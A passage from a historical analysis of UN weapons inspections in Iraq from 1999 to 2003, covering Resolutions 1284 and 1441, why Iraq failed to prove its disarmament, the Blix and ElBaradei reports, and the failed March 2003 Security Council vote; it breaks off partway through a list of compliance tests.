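The American officials behind the second operation had considered the risk of discrediting the inspectors but decided that discovery was unlikely. Much of the harm from that misjudgement fell on other governments, which had also relied on the inspectorate and now lost it.

### Resolution 1284

At the end of January 1999 the Council asked Brazil's ambassador, Celso Amorim, to chair a panel on how to resume disarmament. The panel reported in March that the bulk of Iraq's banned programmes was gone but that important gaps remained, especially in biology. According to Springer, in *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*, it recommended monitoring that was "if anything, more intrusive" than before. It also wanted inspectors to be UN employees wherever possible instead of experts on loan from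 governments. The panel left the Council to decide how to get Iraq to agree.

The Council did not adopt Resolution 1284, which grew out of a British and Dutch proposal, until 17 December 1999. According to the Washington Institute, the United States helped soften the draft to meet French and Russian concerns. The resolution replaced UNSCOM with UNMOVIC. The new inspectors had the same right to go anywhere without conditions, but their chairman had less freedom than UNSCOM's. The Council would approve the chairman's appointment and UNMOVIC's structure and work programme, and a panel of commissioners would advise on important decisions.

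The terms for Iraq were also easier. The Council now intended to suspend most civilian sanctions before Iraq had finished disarming, if Iraq cooperated for 120 days after the new monitoring system was running and made progress on the main remaining tasks, which UNMOVIC had to define precisely. The Council also removed the limit on oil sales without waiting for Iraq to admit inspectors, and asked experts to study how foreign oil companies might invest in Iraq.

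However, the offer was still a weak assurance. The resolution, printed in full in the United Nations' *Security Council Establishes New Monitoring Commission for Iraq Adopting Resolution 1284 (1999)* (1999), only "expresses its intention" to suspend the sanctions, so relief would need another decision. A suspension would lapse after 120 days unless the Council renewed it. It would also end within five working days of a report that Iraq was not cooperating, unless the Council decided otherwise. The United States or Britain could block any of these decisions, so the reverse veto remained in a new form.

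China, France, Malaysia and Russia abstained, largely over this point. China's ambassador asked why Iraq would cooperate if it saw no prospect of sanctions ending, and wanted them suspended automatically after a favourable report. France found the criteria for suspending and lifting sanctions ambiguous, and Malaysia wanted a definite timetable for ending them. Lavrov acknowledged that the sponsors had made useful changes, including requiring "progress" on the remaining tasks instead of full completion. But he blamed the deadlock on the United States and Britain, and said that Russia's decision not to block the resolution did not oblige it to accept the use of force to implement it.

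Iraq refused to let the new inspectors in. It already had the concession on oil sales, and three of the five permanent members had abstained in the vote on the terms.

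## Why Iraq did not show that its weapons were gone

When Iraq refused to admit the new inspectors at the end of 1999, it had very little left for them to find. It had secretly destroyed most of its undeclared weapons in the summer of 1991 and kept no records that would have let anyone check. For the next twelve years its government wanted above all to end the embargo, yet never gave the inspectors convincing proof that the weapons were gone.

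### The secret destruction of 1991

Saddam Hussein at first thought he could outlast the inspections. He expected sanctions to last three years at most, according to the Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country after the invasion. The gaps in Iraq's declarations of April 1991 were deliberate. Hussein Kamel, who ran the weapons industries, told the scientist preparing the nuclear declaration to mention only what outsiders already knew. Tariq Aziz feared that any admission would give the United States a pretext to attack. *Sanctions with Inspectors*, the Iraq chapter of political scientist Reid Pauly's book on coercion, gives both details and draws on Iraqi records and recordings that coalition troops captured in 2003.

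The inspectors were far more thorough than Iraqi officials had expected. In July Saddam ordered Kamel to destroy large numbers of undeclared weapons, so that Iraq's false declarations would become true. Iraq also got rid of most of the paperwork, since a record of destroying a weapon would have shown that Iraq had owned it. Mahdi Obeidi, who had run the centrifuge programme, had to disguise the programme's laboratory at Rashdiya. His workers stripped the building to its frame, carted away the topsoil and put up a replica with no detectable traces of enriched uranium.

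Saddam's science adviser, Amir al-Saadi, later told the Iraq Survey Group that the decision to destroy the weapons secretly had done Iraq as much harm as the invasion of Kuwait. Saddam saw the destruction as a concession. In a recording from August 1991, he complained that he had given the Americans everything, including the missiles and the chemical and biological weapons, and had received "not even a piece of bread" in return. But the US government could not reward Iraq for destroying weapons in secret.

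### What the Iraq Survey Group found

Duelfer, UNSCOM's former deputy chairman, recalls in *Finding the Truth* that the group worked from May 2003 to September 2004. He led it in its last months and presented the results to the US Senate on 6 October 2004, according to Kerr's *Duelfer Disproves U.S. WMD Claims*. The table summarizes the key findings of the group's report, which opens with a chapter titled *Regime Strategic Intent*.

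| Area | Weapons and programmes of 1991 | Later activity |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Saddam ended the programme in 1991 | No concerted effort to restart it, and Iraq's ability to do so decayed |
| Chemical | Iraq destroyed its undeclared stockpile in 1991 | No credible sign of new production, though Iraq could probably have made large quantities of mustard agent within three to six months |
| Biological | Iraq apparently destroyed its undeclared weapons in 1991 and 1992 | Iraq enlarged the Al-Hakam plant from 1992 to 1994 and abandoned the programme in late 1995 |
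| Missiles | No sign that Iraq kept any Scud-type missiles after 1991 | Iraq built the Al-Samoud II, which exceeded the 150 km limit, and drew up designs for ranges of 400 to 1,000 km |

The biological findings complicate the claim that Iraq had nothing to hide after 1991. Iraq was preparing Al-Hakam for much larger fermentation tanks while denying that it had a biological weapons programme. Until 1995, its lies therefore protected its ability to produce such weapons as well as hiding the programme's existence, but after that they mostly concerned past activity.

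Even the Iraq Survey Group could not account for everything. It could not rule out that the remains of up to 25 biological bombs were still undiscovered, and it found bacterial seed stocks that an Iraqi official had kept until 2003. Its investigators could read captured files, question imprisoned officials and search the whole country. UNSCOM had none of these advantages, so Iraq probably could not have met the commission's demand for complete proof after 1991, even with full cooperation.

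The group also concluded that Saddam meant to rebuild his arsenal once sanctions ended. It found no written plan and relied largely on what aides had heard or inferred. Two scientists recalled Kamel telling a large audience in 1993 that the programmes would resume and expand after the inspectors left. But Abd al-Tawab Huwaysh, the minister for military industry, said Saddam had told officials several times that Iraq would not return to such weapons if the Council kept its promises, including its promise of a Middle East free of them. Many of the witnesses were prisoners who expected to stand trial. It is plausible that Saddam wanted the weapons back, but how much he would have risked to get them is unknown.

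### The theory that Iraq was bluffing

After the invasion, many people concluded that Saddam had deliberately left doubt about whether Iraq still had banned weapons, to deter Iran, Israel and rebels at home. Iran was certainly his main reason for valuing these weapons. After his capture, he told an FBI interviewer that he had worried more about Iran discovering Iraq's weakness than about the American response to his keeping inspectors out. Until late 2002, he encouraged his own generals to believe that he had something in reserve.

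The captured records give the theory little support, and Pauly found no new evidence for it in them. In a recording from 1998, Saddam worried that even his own colleagues might think Iraq still had hidden weapons, and insisted, "We have nothing; not even one screw". In December 2002 he told his generals that Iraq had no hidden weapons, and their morale fell sharply.

The theory that Saddam pretended to have weapons to deter Iran fits poorly with what Iraq hid. From 1991 to 1995 Iraq concealed documents and equipment to persuade outsiders that it had no undeclared weapons, whereas a bluff would have required them to believe that it did. Fear of Iran may have made Saddam less eager to correct the impression that he still had weapons, but it does not explain why Iraq obstructed the inspectors.

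### The cheater's dilemma

*Cheater's Dilemma* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2020) offers a better explanation. Each new admission proved that Iraq had lied before, which made the Council less willing to lift sanctions, but continued denial kept the sanctions in place too. Iraq's leaders also had trouble controlling the officials who dealt with the inspectors.

A recorded meeting from May 1995 shows the dilemma. Aziz wanted to admit that Iraq had once had a biological weapons programme, because the gap in its account was embarrassing Russia and France, its best hopes for support on the Council. Kamel also favoured some openness, but advised against admitting that Iraq had put biological agents into weapons. Iraq followed roughly that course in July. Kamel's defection in August exposed the rest, and within a week an Iraqi official had listed the secrets Kamel knew and noted which ones Iraq had already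 declared.

A 2004 CIA review, which Pauly quotes, judged that Iraq then made a "genuine attempt to come clean" while saving face. But the attempt included a new deception. Soldiers had spent nearly two days burning the hidden documents and had destroyed about a quarter of them when the government decided to plant the rest on Kamel's farm and blame him for hiding them. The inspectors noticed pebbles in the dust on the boxes, as if someone had thrown dirt over them. The documents also showed how much Iraq had hidden, so handing them over damaged its credibility more than any other disclosure, even though it was the most honest one Iraq made.

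UNSCOM responded by investigating how Iraq hid things, which led it to the guard units and security services that also protected Saddam. He believed that inspectors could pinpoint his location for American bombers, and in late 1998 he kept them out of a party headquarters for that reason, according to a former official. The American eavesdropping through UNSCOM and the targets of Operation Desert Fox gave this fear some basis. Officials also hid illegal purchases of conventional arms, files on prisoners and evidence of human rights abuses. Inspectors waiting outside a locked building could not tell whether Iraq was hiding weapons or these other secrets.

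Braut-Hegghammer points out that officials kept acting as if they had something to hide even after Saddam ordered full cooperation in August 1995. The government tried to enforce its orders by having about 500 nuclear scientists and officials sign promises to hide nothing. In 1997 Huwaysh made employees certify, on pain of death, that they had no weapons documents, and they handed over rooms full of papers. Yet a few scientists kept material at home, and after the inspectors left, Huwaysh's own organization hid purchases from the Iraqi office responsible for enforcing the UN's rules. Others feared that a disclosure would anger Saddam even if he had authorized it.

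The leadership also gave orders to hide evidence, so disobedience explains only part of the problem. In July 1998 inspectors at air force headquarters found a document listing the chemical weapons that Iraq had used in its war with Iran, but Iraqi officials snatched it back. A court then imprisoned the brigadier in charge, who had failed to hide the document despite having more than an hour to do so. Saddam personally set up a committee to remove such papers from the weapons industries. The head of Iraq's monitoring office later explained that the government feared Iranian claims for compensation.

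By the time of the war, even Iraq's honest attempts to clean up looked like concealment. In February 2003 the US secretary of state, Colin Powell, told the UN about an intercepted order to remove references to "nerve agents" from military instructions. A Pentagon study of captured records concluded that Powell and the intelligence agencies had misread the order, according to Arms Control Today's *Pentagon Details Hussein's Pre-Invasion Efforts*. A CIA review of January 2006 faulted the agency's analysts for not looking at such behaviour "through an Iraqi prism" (National Security Archive, 2012).

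### The assurance dilemma

The cheater's dilemma is mainly about Iraq's past lies and its bureaucracy. Pauly (2025), in *The Art of Coercion*, puts more of the blame on the governments making the threats. A threat works only if the target believes that complying will spare it punishment. Pauly uses the term "assurance dilemma" for the problem that steps that make a threat more believable, such as massing troops or tightening sanctions, also make it harder to believe that the target will be spared if it complies.

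The book gives three reasons why a target may expect punishment even if it complies, and all of them applied to Iraq. The governments coercing it may have other demands, as the United States did. They may disagree, so that satisfying France and Russia achieves nothing if the United States is still unsatisfied. And a concession may reveal something that leads to further punishment, as the documents of 1995 did.

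To test the argument, Pauly rates how credible Iraq's leaders found the prospect of relief in each period. The ratings are high at the start of 1991, medium for 1991–1993 and 1995, and low for 1994 and 1996–1998. Iraq made significant concessions in the periods rated high or medium and none in the others. The threat of punishment was credible throughout, so it cannot explain why Iraq's concessions varied.

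The recordings support much of this. In November 1993 Iraq accepted long-term monitoring, hoping that the Council would lift sanctions at once. When it did not, Saddam moved troops towards Kuwait in October 1994 to put pressure on the Council, then backed down. Early in 1995, after inspectors reopened questions about missiles, he complained that a file was not closed if people kept looking for its key. At meetings between November 1995 and January 1996, his vice-presidents said that lifting the oil embargo had become a political matter and could not happen because of American elections. Saddam eventually described Iraq's choice as "sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors".

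The evidence for Pauly's theory is weakest for 1995. Saddam's circle was deeply pessimistic about sanctions relief that spring and summer, and Iraq disclosed more in August because Kamel's defection had left it few secrets to keep. Pauly counts this as a form of assurance, since Iraq no longer had to fear that its admissions would reveal anything new, but that is different from believing that sanctions would end. There is also another possible explanation for Iraq's behaviour in 1996–1998, when the oil-for-food programme was reviving its economy. The Iraq Survey Group thought the recovery had made the government more confident, so Iraq may have cooperated less partly because it was suffering less.

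Saddam may also have overestimated how much Washington knew. He thought the CIA was much better at spying than it was, according to The Vindicator's *The CIA misread Saddam*. If he assumed that the Americans knew the weapons were gone, their continued accusations would have looked to him like an excuse.

### When full disclosure pays

A simple calculation combines these explanations. Suppose relief from sanctions is worth 100 points to the Iraqi government. Full disclosure subtracts 30, because it exposes old lies and opens the security services to outsiders. Let *p* be the chance of relief after full disclosure, and *q* the chance that the embargo collapses while Iraq continues to conceal. Disclosure is then worth 100*p* − 30, and concealment 100*q*. If *q* is 0.1, Iraq should disclose only if *p* is above 0.4.

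The table applies this to five situations. The numbers are invented, and only the comparisons matter.

| Situation | Disclosure | Concealment | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relief likely (*p* = 0.6) | 60 − 30 = 30 | 10 | Disclose |
| Relief unlikely (*p* = 0.2) | 20 − 30 = −10 | 10 | Conceal |
| Relief unlikely, but the secret is already out | 20 − 5 = 15 | 0 | Disclose |
| Relief unlikely, and air strikes costing 50 follow only if Iraq conceals | 20 − 30 = −10 | 10 − 50 = −40 | Disclose |
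| Relief unlikely, and air strikes costing 50 follow either way | 20 − 30 − 50 = −60 | 10 − 50 = −40 | Conceal |

The third situation resembles August 1995. Kamel's defection reduced what Iraq would lose by telling the truth, here from 30 to 5, and left concealment with no chance of success. The last two situations differ only in whether Iraq can avoid the air strikes by complying. When it can, the threat makes disclosure the better choice even though relief from sanctions is unlikely. Otherwise, the strikes make Iraq worse off without changing its decision, however severe they are.

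Braut-Hegghammer argues that disclosure can itself reduce *p*. A government might confess believing that its chance of relief is 0.5, then find that the shock of the confession has cut it to 0.2. Smuggling also raises *q*. If Iraq thought the embargo had an even chance of collapsing by itself, *p* would have to be above 0.8 for disclosure to make sense. By 2002, according to al-Saadi, Saddam thought the end of sanctions was inevitable.

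### Regime change as American policy

The United States could veto any Council decision to lift the oil embargo, so *p* depended largely on what Washington wanted. In May 1991, weeks after the Council set the ceasefire terms, President George H. W. Bush said he did not want sanctions lifted while Saddam remained in power.

The Clinton administration made this more explicit. In March 1997 Madeleine Albright, the secretary of state, called for a change of government in Iraq and said the United States did "not agree with nations who argue" that sanctions should end if Iraq met its obligations on weapons. Resolution 687, which the United States had voted for, had promised to lift the sanctions on Iraq's oil exports on that condition.

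In October 1998 Congress passed the Iraq Liberation Act, which made it US policy to support removing Saddam's government. Clinton signed it on 31 October, the day Iraq blocked UNSCOM's remaining monitoring. At the signing, he looked forward to a new Iraqi government that could rejoin "normal international life".

The act cannot have caused the break with the inspectors, because Iraq had already suspended inspections on 5 August. Saddam had doubted American intentions since 1991, and his doubts grew that summer because a test found traces of the nerve agent VX on Iraqi warhead fragments. An American laboratory confirmed the result, while French and Swiss tests were inconclusive. Iraq accused the Americans of tampering with the samples. Al-Saadi told the Iraq Survey Group, "We lost faith with UNSCOM after VX".

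The act did make the problem harder to repair. Before 1998, Iraqi leaders could still discuss whether some further step might satisfy the Council. Now the United States, the Council's most powerful member, wanted Saddam to give up power, and any president who offered him sanctions relief would have had to defend it before a Congress that had voted for his removal. Pauly agrees that from this point the size of the American demand mattered as well as the missing assurance, and concedes that the theory does not explain why Iraq readmitted inspectors in 2002, when Saddam had little reason to expect relief.

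American leaders had reasons not to promise to lift the embargo. If the Iraq Survey Group was right about Saddam's intentions, lifting it would have given more oil money to a ruler who hoped to rearm. Under Resolution 715, long-term monitoring would have continued after the embargo ended, which should have reduced that risk. But the inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, and the monitoring stopped.

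## 2002–2003: Resolution 1441 and the return of the inspectors

Iraq kept UNMOVIC out for almost three years after the Council created it. On 12 September 2002 President George W. Bush told the UN General Assembly that the United States would seek new Council resolutions to disarm Iraq. Four days later Iraq agreed to let inspectors return without conditions.

The inspectors did not legally need a new resolution. Kerr (2002) reported in *U.S., Security Council Debate* that UNMOVIC was ready to start on 19 October, but its head, the Swedish diplomat Hans Blix, decided to wait for the Council. The members did not agree on a text until 8 November, and inspections began on 27 November. The negotiations gave the inspectors stronger powers and the backing of a unanimous vote, but delayed their work by more than five weeks.

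### The first American draft

The United States and Britain finished a joint draft on 25 September, based on an American text. It would have authorized states to use "all necessary means", the phrase that had authorized the 1991 war, if Iraq both made a false statement in a new weapons declaration and failed in any way to cooperate. The Council would not have had to meet first. The table compares the draft, as printed in Global Policy Forum's *US-Britain Draft of Resolution in the UN* (2002), with the UN Security Council's *Resolution 1441 (2002)*.

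| Subject | September draft | Resolution 1441 |
|---|---|---|
| Force | Further breach authorizes "all necessary means" | No authorization, but a reminder of "serious consequences" |
| Council's role after a breach | None | Meets at once to "consider the situation" |
| Inspection teams | Any permanent member may ask for a place on any team | UNMOVIC and the IAEA choose their own staff |
| Armed protection | UN security forces accompany the teams | UN guards protect the inspectors' facilities |
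| Closing off a site | UN forces or member states enforce no-fly and no-drive zones | Iraq must stop all movement around the site |
| Presidential sites | Unrestricted access | Unrestricted access |

The draft resolution's sponsors did not expect to keep all of its terms. In a conference call on the draft, Condoleezza Rice, Bush's national security adviser, said it was "important to have things in the resolution to discard later". The Iraq Inquiry, Britain's official investigation of the war, reports the remark in *Development of UK Strategy and Options, September to November 2002*. France and Russia therefore won some concessions that Washington had always been ready to make. Jeremy Greenstock, the British ambassador to the UN, feared that other members would see the draft as a pretext for war.

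Council members disagreed over the clause on force. Jack Straw, the British foreign secretary, wanted to put inspections and consequences into one resolution, because a second would give France and Russia a veto over military action. He also thought Iraq was more likely to yield to a single tough text. France wanted two resolutions, the first to send in inspectors and the second, if they failed, to decide what to do. MEED's *Tough talk on Iraq as US pushes for new resolution* reported that President Jacques Chirac of France was "totally hostile" to the draft because it provided for automatic intervention. MEED's *Wrangles over Iraq resolution go on* reported that Russia's ambassador, Sergey Lavrov, objected to automatic intervention and to "unimplementable, unrealistic demands".

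British diplomats in Paris thought the French were worried about the UN's credibility, their own influence, Western interests in the Middle East and unrest among Muslims in France. But the French government told the British that it would support force if inspections had run their course and Iraq had again seriously misbehaved, even if another permanent member vetoed the resolution.

### From "decide" to "consider"

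On 16 October, the Council began an open debate in which most speakers favoured a two-stage approach. The same day, the United States dropped the phrase "all necessary means" from its draft. It proposed instead that the Council meet immediately after a report of a breach to "consider" the situation. It would not accept the word "decide", which would have conceded that the choice to go to war belonged to the Council.

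The next day Straw pressed the French foreign minister, Dominique de Villepin, to accept the offer. Straw argued that "consider" in English implied a later decision, and that the Americans accepted that another meeting implied a second resolution. He added that France could state its own reading when it voted. De Villepin called the text very good and accepted the need for some ambiguity.

Also on 17 October, Straw met Prime Minister Tony Blair and the defence secretary. They concluded that if Blix reported a breach and France or Russia vetoed a second resolution, Britain and the United States would act anyway. Britain was encouraging France to expect a second vote while preparing to disregard a veto. However, Straw told Parliament before the November vote that Britain reserved the right to act despite a veto, so France had some public warning.

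On 23 October the United States presented its draft to all fifteen members. Preston (2002), in *Security Council Gets US Proposal on Disarming Iraq*, explained that Washington wanted to show France and Russia how much support it had. Two days later France and Russia circulated their own texts, which left out the words "material breach". Lavrov told the American ambassador, John Negroponte, that Russia would veto the US draft. Greenstock at first thought this was hard bargaining, but by 1 November he thought that China, France and Russia might be close to a joint veto. Washington made further changes over the following week.

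### Six paragraphs

In paragraph 1 the Council found that Iraq "has been and remains in material breach" of its obligations, and in the preamble it recalled the 1990 authorization of force. Anyone who accepted the revival argument could have treated paragraph 1 alone as permission for war.

Paragraph 2 was one of the late changes, and its drafters meant it as a "firebreak". The Council gave Iraq "a final opportunity to comply" while "acknowledging paragraph 1". This suspended the consequences of the breach without withdrawing the finding of breach there, but the paragraph did not specify who would judge whether Iraq had wasted the opportunity.

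Paragraph 4 defined a "further material breach" as false statements or omissions in Iraq's declaration "and" failure to comply and cooperate fully. Negroponte confirmed to the other permanent members that an omission alone would not count. France had proposed that a failure should be a breach only "when assessed by the Security Council". Under the final text, Iraq's conduct "shall constitute" a breach, which is then reported to the Council "for assessment". The Americans could therefore argue that the breach existed before the Council met, while the French could argue that the Council had to assess it.

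The negotiators also argued over "and" and "or". France and Russia insisted that paragraph 4 refer to "paragraphs 11 and 12". Because paragraph 11 covers reports by the heads of UNMOVIC and the IAEA, the "and" suggested that the inspectors, not a member government, would start the process. But paragraph 12 has the Council meet after a report under "paragraphs 4 or 11". Britain kept that "or" so that a government could bring its own complaint.

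Under paragraph 11, the inspectors had to report "any interference" with inspections and "any failure" to disarm. Greenstock had suggested limiting the first requirement to systematic interference, but the stricter wording stayed, so in principle a single locked door could be enough to bring the matter before the Council.

Paragraph 12 of Resolution 1441 required the Council to meet and "consider the situation and the need for full compliance", but not to vote. At Russia's request, the sponsors changed the paragraph's wording from "restore" international peace and security to "secure" it. The 1990 authorization of force had used "restore", so the change removed one similarity in wording between the two resolutions.

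In paragraph 13 the Council recalled, "in that context", that it had repeatedly warned Iraq of "serious consequences". The American Society of International Law's *Security Council Resolution 1441 on Iraq's Final Opportunity to Comply* notes that the phrase was widely understood to include armed force. Yet the Council was repeating old warnings, and "in that context" tied them to the meeting provided for in paragraph 12. France could therefore say that the Council would choose the consequences, while the United States could say that Iraq already knew what they were.

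The only incentive the resolution gave Iraq to comply was the chance to avoid war. Britain and Russia mentioned lifting sanctions in their speeches, but the resolution did not offer any sanctions relief in return for compliance.

### Two meanings of automaticity

All fifteen members voted in favour, including Syria, the only Arab state on the Council. The record of the UN Security Council's *4644th meeting* (2002) shows that they had not agreed on what they were voting for:

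- Negroponte said the text contained no "hidden triggers" and no "automaticity". But if the Council failed to act decisively, it did "not constrain any Member State" from defending itself or enforcing UN resolutions.
- Greenstock also denied any automaticity. He said that a further breach would return to the Council "for discussion" and that Britain would expect it "to meet its responsibilities".
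- The French ambassador, Jean-David Levitte, welcomed the disappearance of "all ambiguity" and all elements of automaticity.
- Mexico's ambassador said that force would need "prior explicit authorization" from the Council, and Ireland's that any further action was for the Council to decide.
- Syria's delegate said that the sponsors, France and Russia had promised that nobody would use the resolution as a pretext for attacking Iraq.

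In a joint statement, China, France and Russia said that the resolution "excludes any automaticity in the use of force". They mentioned only the inspectors as a source of reports of Iraqi breaches, whereas Negroponte had also included member states.

Washington and Paris could both claim to have won because they understood the absence of automaticity differently. The United States took it to mean that the resolution did not itself start a war and that the Council would have a chance to talk first, while France took it to mean that the Council would remain in control at each stage. Bush said that day that he had agreed to discuss a breach "without jeopardising our freedom of action".

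John Holmes, then British ambassador in Paris, told the Iraq Inquiry that the French knew the wording of Resolution 1441 did not guarantee a second Council decision, and that "everybody knew that this was ambiguous". He said they were also reluctant to establish that only the Council could ever authorize force. France had joined NATO's bombing of Serbia over Kosovo in 1999 without Council authorization.

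The Council's members had used similarly ambiguous language in March 1998, when they threatened Iraq with "severest consequences". The stakes were higher in 2002 because Bush had held congressional authorization to use force since 16 October and American forces were preparing to invade. A clearer resolution would probably have failed, since the United States rejected any requirement for a second vote and Russia, France and China refused to authorize war in advance. The ambiguous wording allowed the members to make a united demand, which Iraq accepted within days. It also postponed their disagreement over whether war required a second vote until they had less time to settle it.

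### Sixteen weeks of inspections

Inspectors resumed work on 27 November. On 7 December Iraq handed over the declaration that paragraph 3 required, about 12,000 pages long. Straw had warned in September that asking for one was "a very dangerous proposal", because Saddam Hussein would probably produce a huge document to divide the permanent members and gain time. Blix told the Council that most of the declaration reprinted earlier material and that it did little to resolve the old questions about missing weapons.

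The inspectors worked quickly. The Arms Control Association's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003* gives these totals for the period up to the war:

| | UNMOVIC | IAEA |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections | 731 | 237 |
| Sites visited | 411 | 148 |
| Sites never inspected before | 88 | 27 |

The inspectors averaged almost nine inspections a day. About 30 per cent of UNMOVIC's inspections concerned missiles, 28 per cent biological weapons and 22 per cent chemical weapons, and the rest combined several fields. Reconnaissance planes flew 16 missions between mid-February and mid-March. Inspectors asked to interview 54 Iraqi scientists in private but managed to hold only 14 such interviews.

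### What Blix and ElBaradei reported

On 27 January 2003 Blix gave the Council a mixed report. Iraq had opened every site the inspectors wanted to see, and with one exception had done so promptly, according to UN News' *Iraq cooperating but needs to do more on 'substance,' Blix tells Security* (2003). But Iraq was obstructing reconnaissance flights and interviews, and Blix said it appeared "not to have come to a genuine acceptance" of disarmament. PBS (2003) reported his main examples:

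- Iraq had not accounted for some 6,500 chemical bombs.
- It had probably made more anthrax than it declared and kept some of it.
- Inspectors had found empty chemical warheads that "could be the tip of a submerged iceberg".

He also listed unanswered questions about the nerve agent VX and said that Iraq had developed missiles that flew beyond the 150-kilometre limit (RFE/RL, 2003).

Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the IAEA, reported more favourably the same day, so supporters and opponents of war could each quote one of the two men. ElBaradei's inspectors had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme, and he asked for a few more months to finish the work.

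Before Blix's *Briefing of the Security Council, 14 February 2003*, Colin Powell had presented the American case to the Council, Blix and ElBaradei had held further talks in Baghdad, and Iraq had accepted the reconnaissance flights. Blix told the Council that the movement of munitions in one of Powell's satellite images could just as easily have been routine. He also announced that outside experts had judged the Al Samoud 2 missile illegal because it could exceed the range limit. ElBaradei again reported no sign of banned nuclear activity.

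Blix ordered Iraq to start destroying the missiles by 1 March, and it did, giving up working weapons while a foreign army assembled on its border. In a press statement on 17 March, the IAEA (2003) reported that Iraq had destroyed 72 missiles and 47 warheads, although the United Nations summary of Blix's final report in June put the number of missiles at 50.

On 7 March Blix reported that Iraq's cooperation, at first somewhat reluctant, had sped up since the end of January (United Nations, 2003). He would not call it the immediate cooperation that the resolution required, and he estimated that the key remaining tasks would take months, not weeks or years.

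ElBaradei used the same meeting to reject two of the main claims about Iraq's nuclear ambitions:

- **Aluminium tubes.** American officials had said that Iraq was trying to buy high-strength tubes for centrifuges. The IAEA examined the tubes' specifications and Iraq's records and found no evidence that they were for anything but artillery rockets.
- **Uranium from Niger.** Documents given to the IAEA appeared to show that Iraq had arranged to buy uranium there. Its experts compared them with genuine letters from Niger's government and concluded that they were forgeries.

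The Iraq Survey Group later confirmed the IAEA's conclusions. The inspectors had therefore corrected a serious intelligence error in under four months, using documents and site visits that outsiders could check.

They could not do the same for chemical and biological weapons. Blix's *Notes for the briefing of the Security Council* (June 2003) record that, apart from the missiles, UNMOVIC never found evidence of continued or resumed weapons programmes, or significant quantities of banned items. The list of items unaccounted for was no shorter than before. Blix warned against concluding "that something exists just because it is unaccounted for", but governments that distrusted Saddam had drawn that conclusion for years.

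### What the military build-up achieved

The threat of invasion very probably got the inspectors back into Iraq. The embargo had failed to do so since 1999, but Iraq offered to readmit them four days after Bush's speech. The Iraq Inquiry judged that the offer was "almost certainly a response". The UN Secretary-General, Kofi Annan, also credited Arab governments with persuading Iraq, but their argument was much stronger once war looked likely.

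The later concessions fit this explanation too. Blix dated the improvement from the end of January, when the build-up was well advanced, and Iraq began to destroy its missiles less than three weeks before the invasion. Saddam had little reason to expect an end to sanctions, but he could still hope that compliance would prevent an attack. He may also have wanted to help France and Russia argue that inspections were working, but they were making that argument to prevent a war, so this motive also depended on the threat of one.

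Military pressure was much less useful for establishing what Iraq had done in the past. It could get inspectors into sites and missiles destroyed, but it could not restore records that Iraq had burned or prove what had happened to its anthrax in 1991. The US and British governments nevertheless treated the missing evidence as a sign of bad faith. Blair told the Iraq Inquiry that inspections were "never a matter of time but a matter of attitude", and that he did not accept that Blix would have found the truth by continuing. Blix probably could not have accounted for every weapon even with more time, but the nuclear findings show that more time could settle some questions, and UNMOVIC had barely begun its private interviews.

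The build-up also left less time for inspections. British officials had estimated in July 2002 that inspectors would need at least six months. On 31 October David Manning, Blair's foreign policy adviser, told Rice that the inspection timetable was "out of sync" with a campaign that might begin in early January. He asked whether they should now plan for the following winter. Rice did not rule it out, but they moved on to other subjects. The French had also noticed that the season for fighting would probably end before the inspections were finished.

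Resolution 1441 set no timetable beyond the inspectors' first update. The earlier Resolution 1284 had allowed up to 60 days to draw up a work programme and required at least 120 days of cooperation, once monitoring was running, before sanctions could be suspended. If UNMOVIC took the full 60 days from 27 November and had its monitoring ready by the end of them, the first judgement on suspension would have come in late May 2003.

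The date of the war was a political choice, because the United States could have waited. But waiting would have meant keeping a large force in the Gulf through the summer, or sending much of it home and weakening the threat that had opened Iraq to inspection. The United States and its allies had not agreed beforehand on how to keep up the pressure for as long as inspections needed. The inspectors worked until 17 March. The UN withdrew its international staff the next day, with what Blix called "full cooperation from the Iraqi side". The war began on 19 March.

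## March 2003: the failed vote and the invasion

The United States did not think it needed another Council decision before invading Iraq, but Britain wanted one, mainly because Tony Blair doubted that Parliament would approve a war without it. According to the Iraq Inquiry, at the end of January 2003 Blair accepted the American timetable of military action by mid-March, and President Bush agreed to support a further resolution to help him. On 10 March Bush told Blair that "the second resolution is for the benefit of Great Britain".

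### The drafts and the count

On 24 February, Britain, Spain and the United States tabled a draft resolution in which the Council would decide that Iraq had "failed to take the final opportunity" offered by Resolution 1441. The draft did not mention force, because British lawyers thought such a finding would be enough to revive the Council's 1990 authorization to use it.

France, Germany and Russia answered with a memorandum calling for faster inspections on a clear timeline. Canada, which had no seat on the Council, suggested a compromise in which the inspectors would set key tasks for Iraq and give a final report on 28 March, and states could use "all necessary means" if Iraq had failed. One of Blair's private secretaries called the Canadian paper "unhelpful", according to the Iraq Inquiry's *Development of UK Strategy and Options, 1 February to 7 March 2003*.

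On 7 March the sponsors introduced a revised draft under which Iraq would have failed to comply unless the Council concluded by 17 March that it was cooperating fully. The United States or Britain could have blocked that conclusion, so the draft contained a new reverse veto.

The sponsors could count on their own votes and Bulgaria's. France, Germany and Russia opposed the resolution, and Britain did not expect support from China or Syria. That left six undecided members: Angola, Cameroon, Chile, Guinea, Mexico and Pakistan. To pass, the resolution needed votes from five of them and no veto.

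British and American leaders overestimated how many votes they had. On 9 March Blair told Ricardo Lagos, the president of Chile, that he thought they had eight, and the next day Colin Powell counted seven solid ones. Jeremy Greenstock, who was negotiating in New York, told the Iraq Inquiry (2016) that he had never reported more than four sure votes. Some of the six undecided members had said at various times in February that they might support the draft, but backed off when the others did not follow.

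### Courting the undecided six

In 1990 James Baker won votes partly through favours to particular governments, but there is much less evidence of specific rewards in 2003. Baroness Amos, a junior British foreign minister, visited the three African members and offered them partnership and a share of British intelligence about Iraq. She reported that all three would rather abstain than choose between Britain and the United States on one side and France and Africa on the other. She added that press stories about "inducements" made it harder for them to give their support.

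David Manning flew to Mexico and Chile with John Scarlett, who chaired the committee that assessed British intelligence. President Vicente Fox of Mexico, who lacked a majority in Congress and faced strong anti-American feeling, wanted the Council to reach a consensus. President Ricardo Lagos of Chile complained that the permanent members were pushing their decision onto others. He said that if President Chirac disagreed with the draft, Chirac should veto it. Bush told Blair he was already putting enormous pressure on Mexico and had been twisting Lagos's arm.

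Lagos also wanted concrete tests of whether Iraq was complying. On 10 March Manning sent him and the White House a list of six:

- Saddam Hussein would announce publicly that Iraq had hidden banned weapons and had now decided to give them up.
- At least 30 Iraqi scientists would give interviews abroad.
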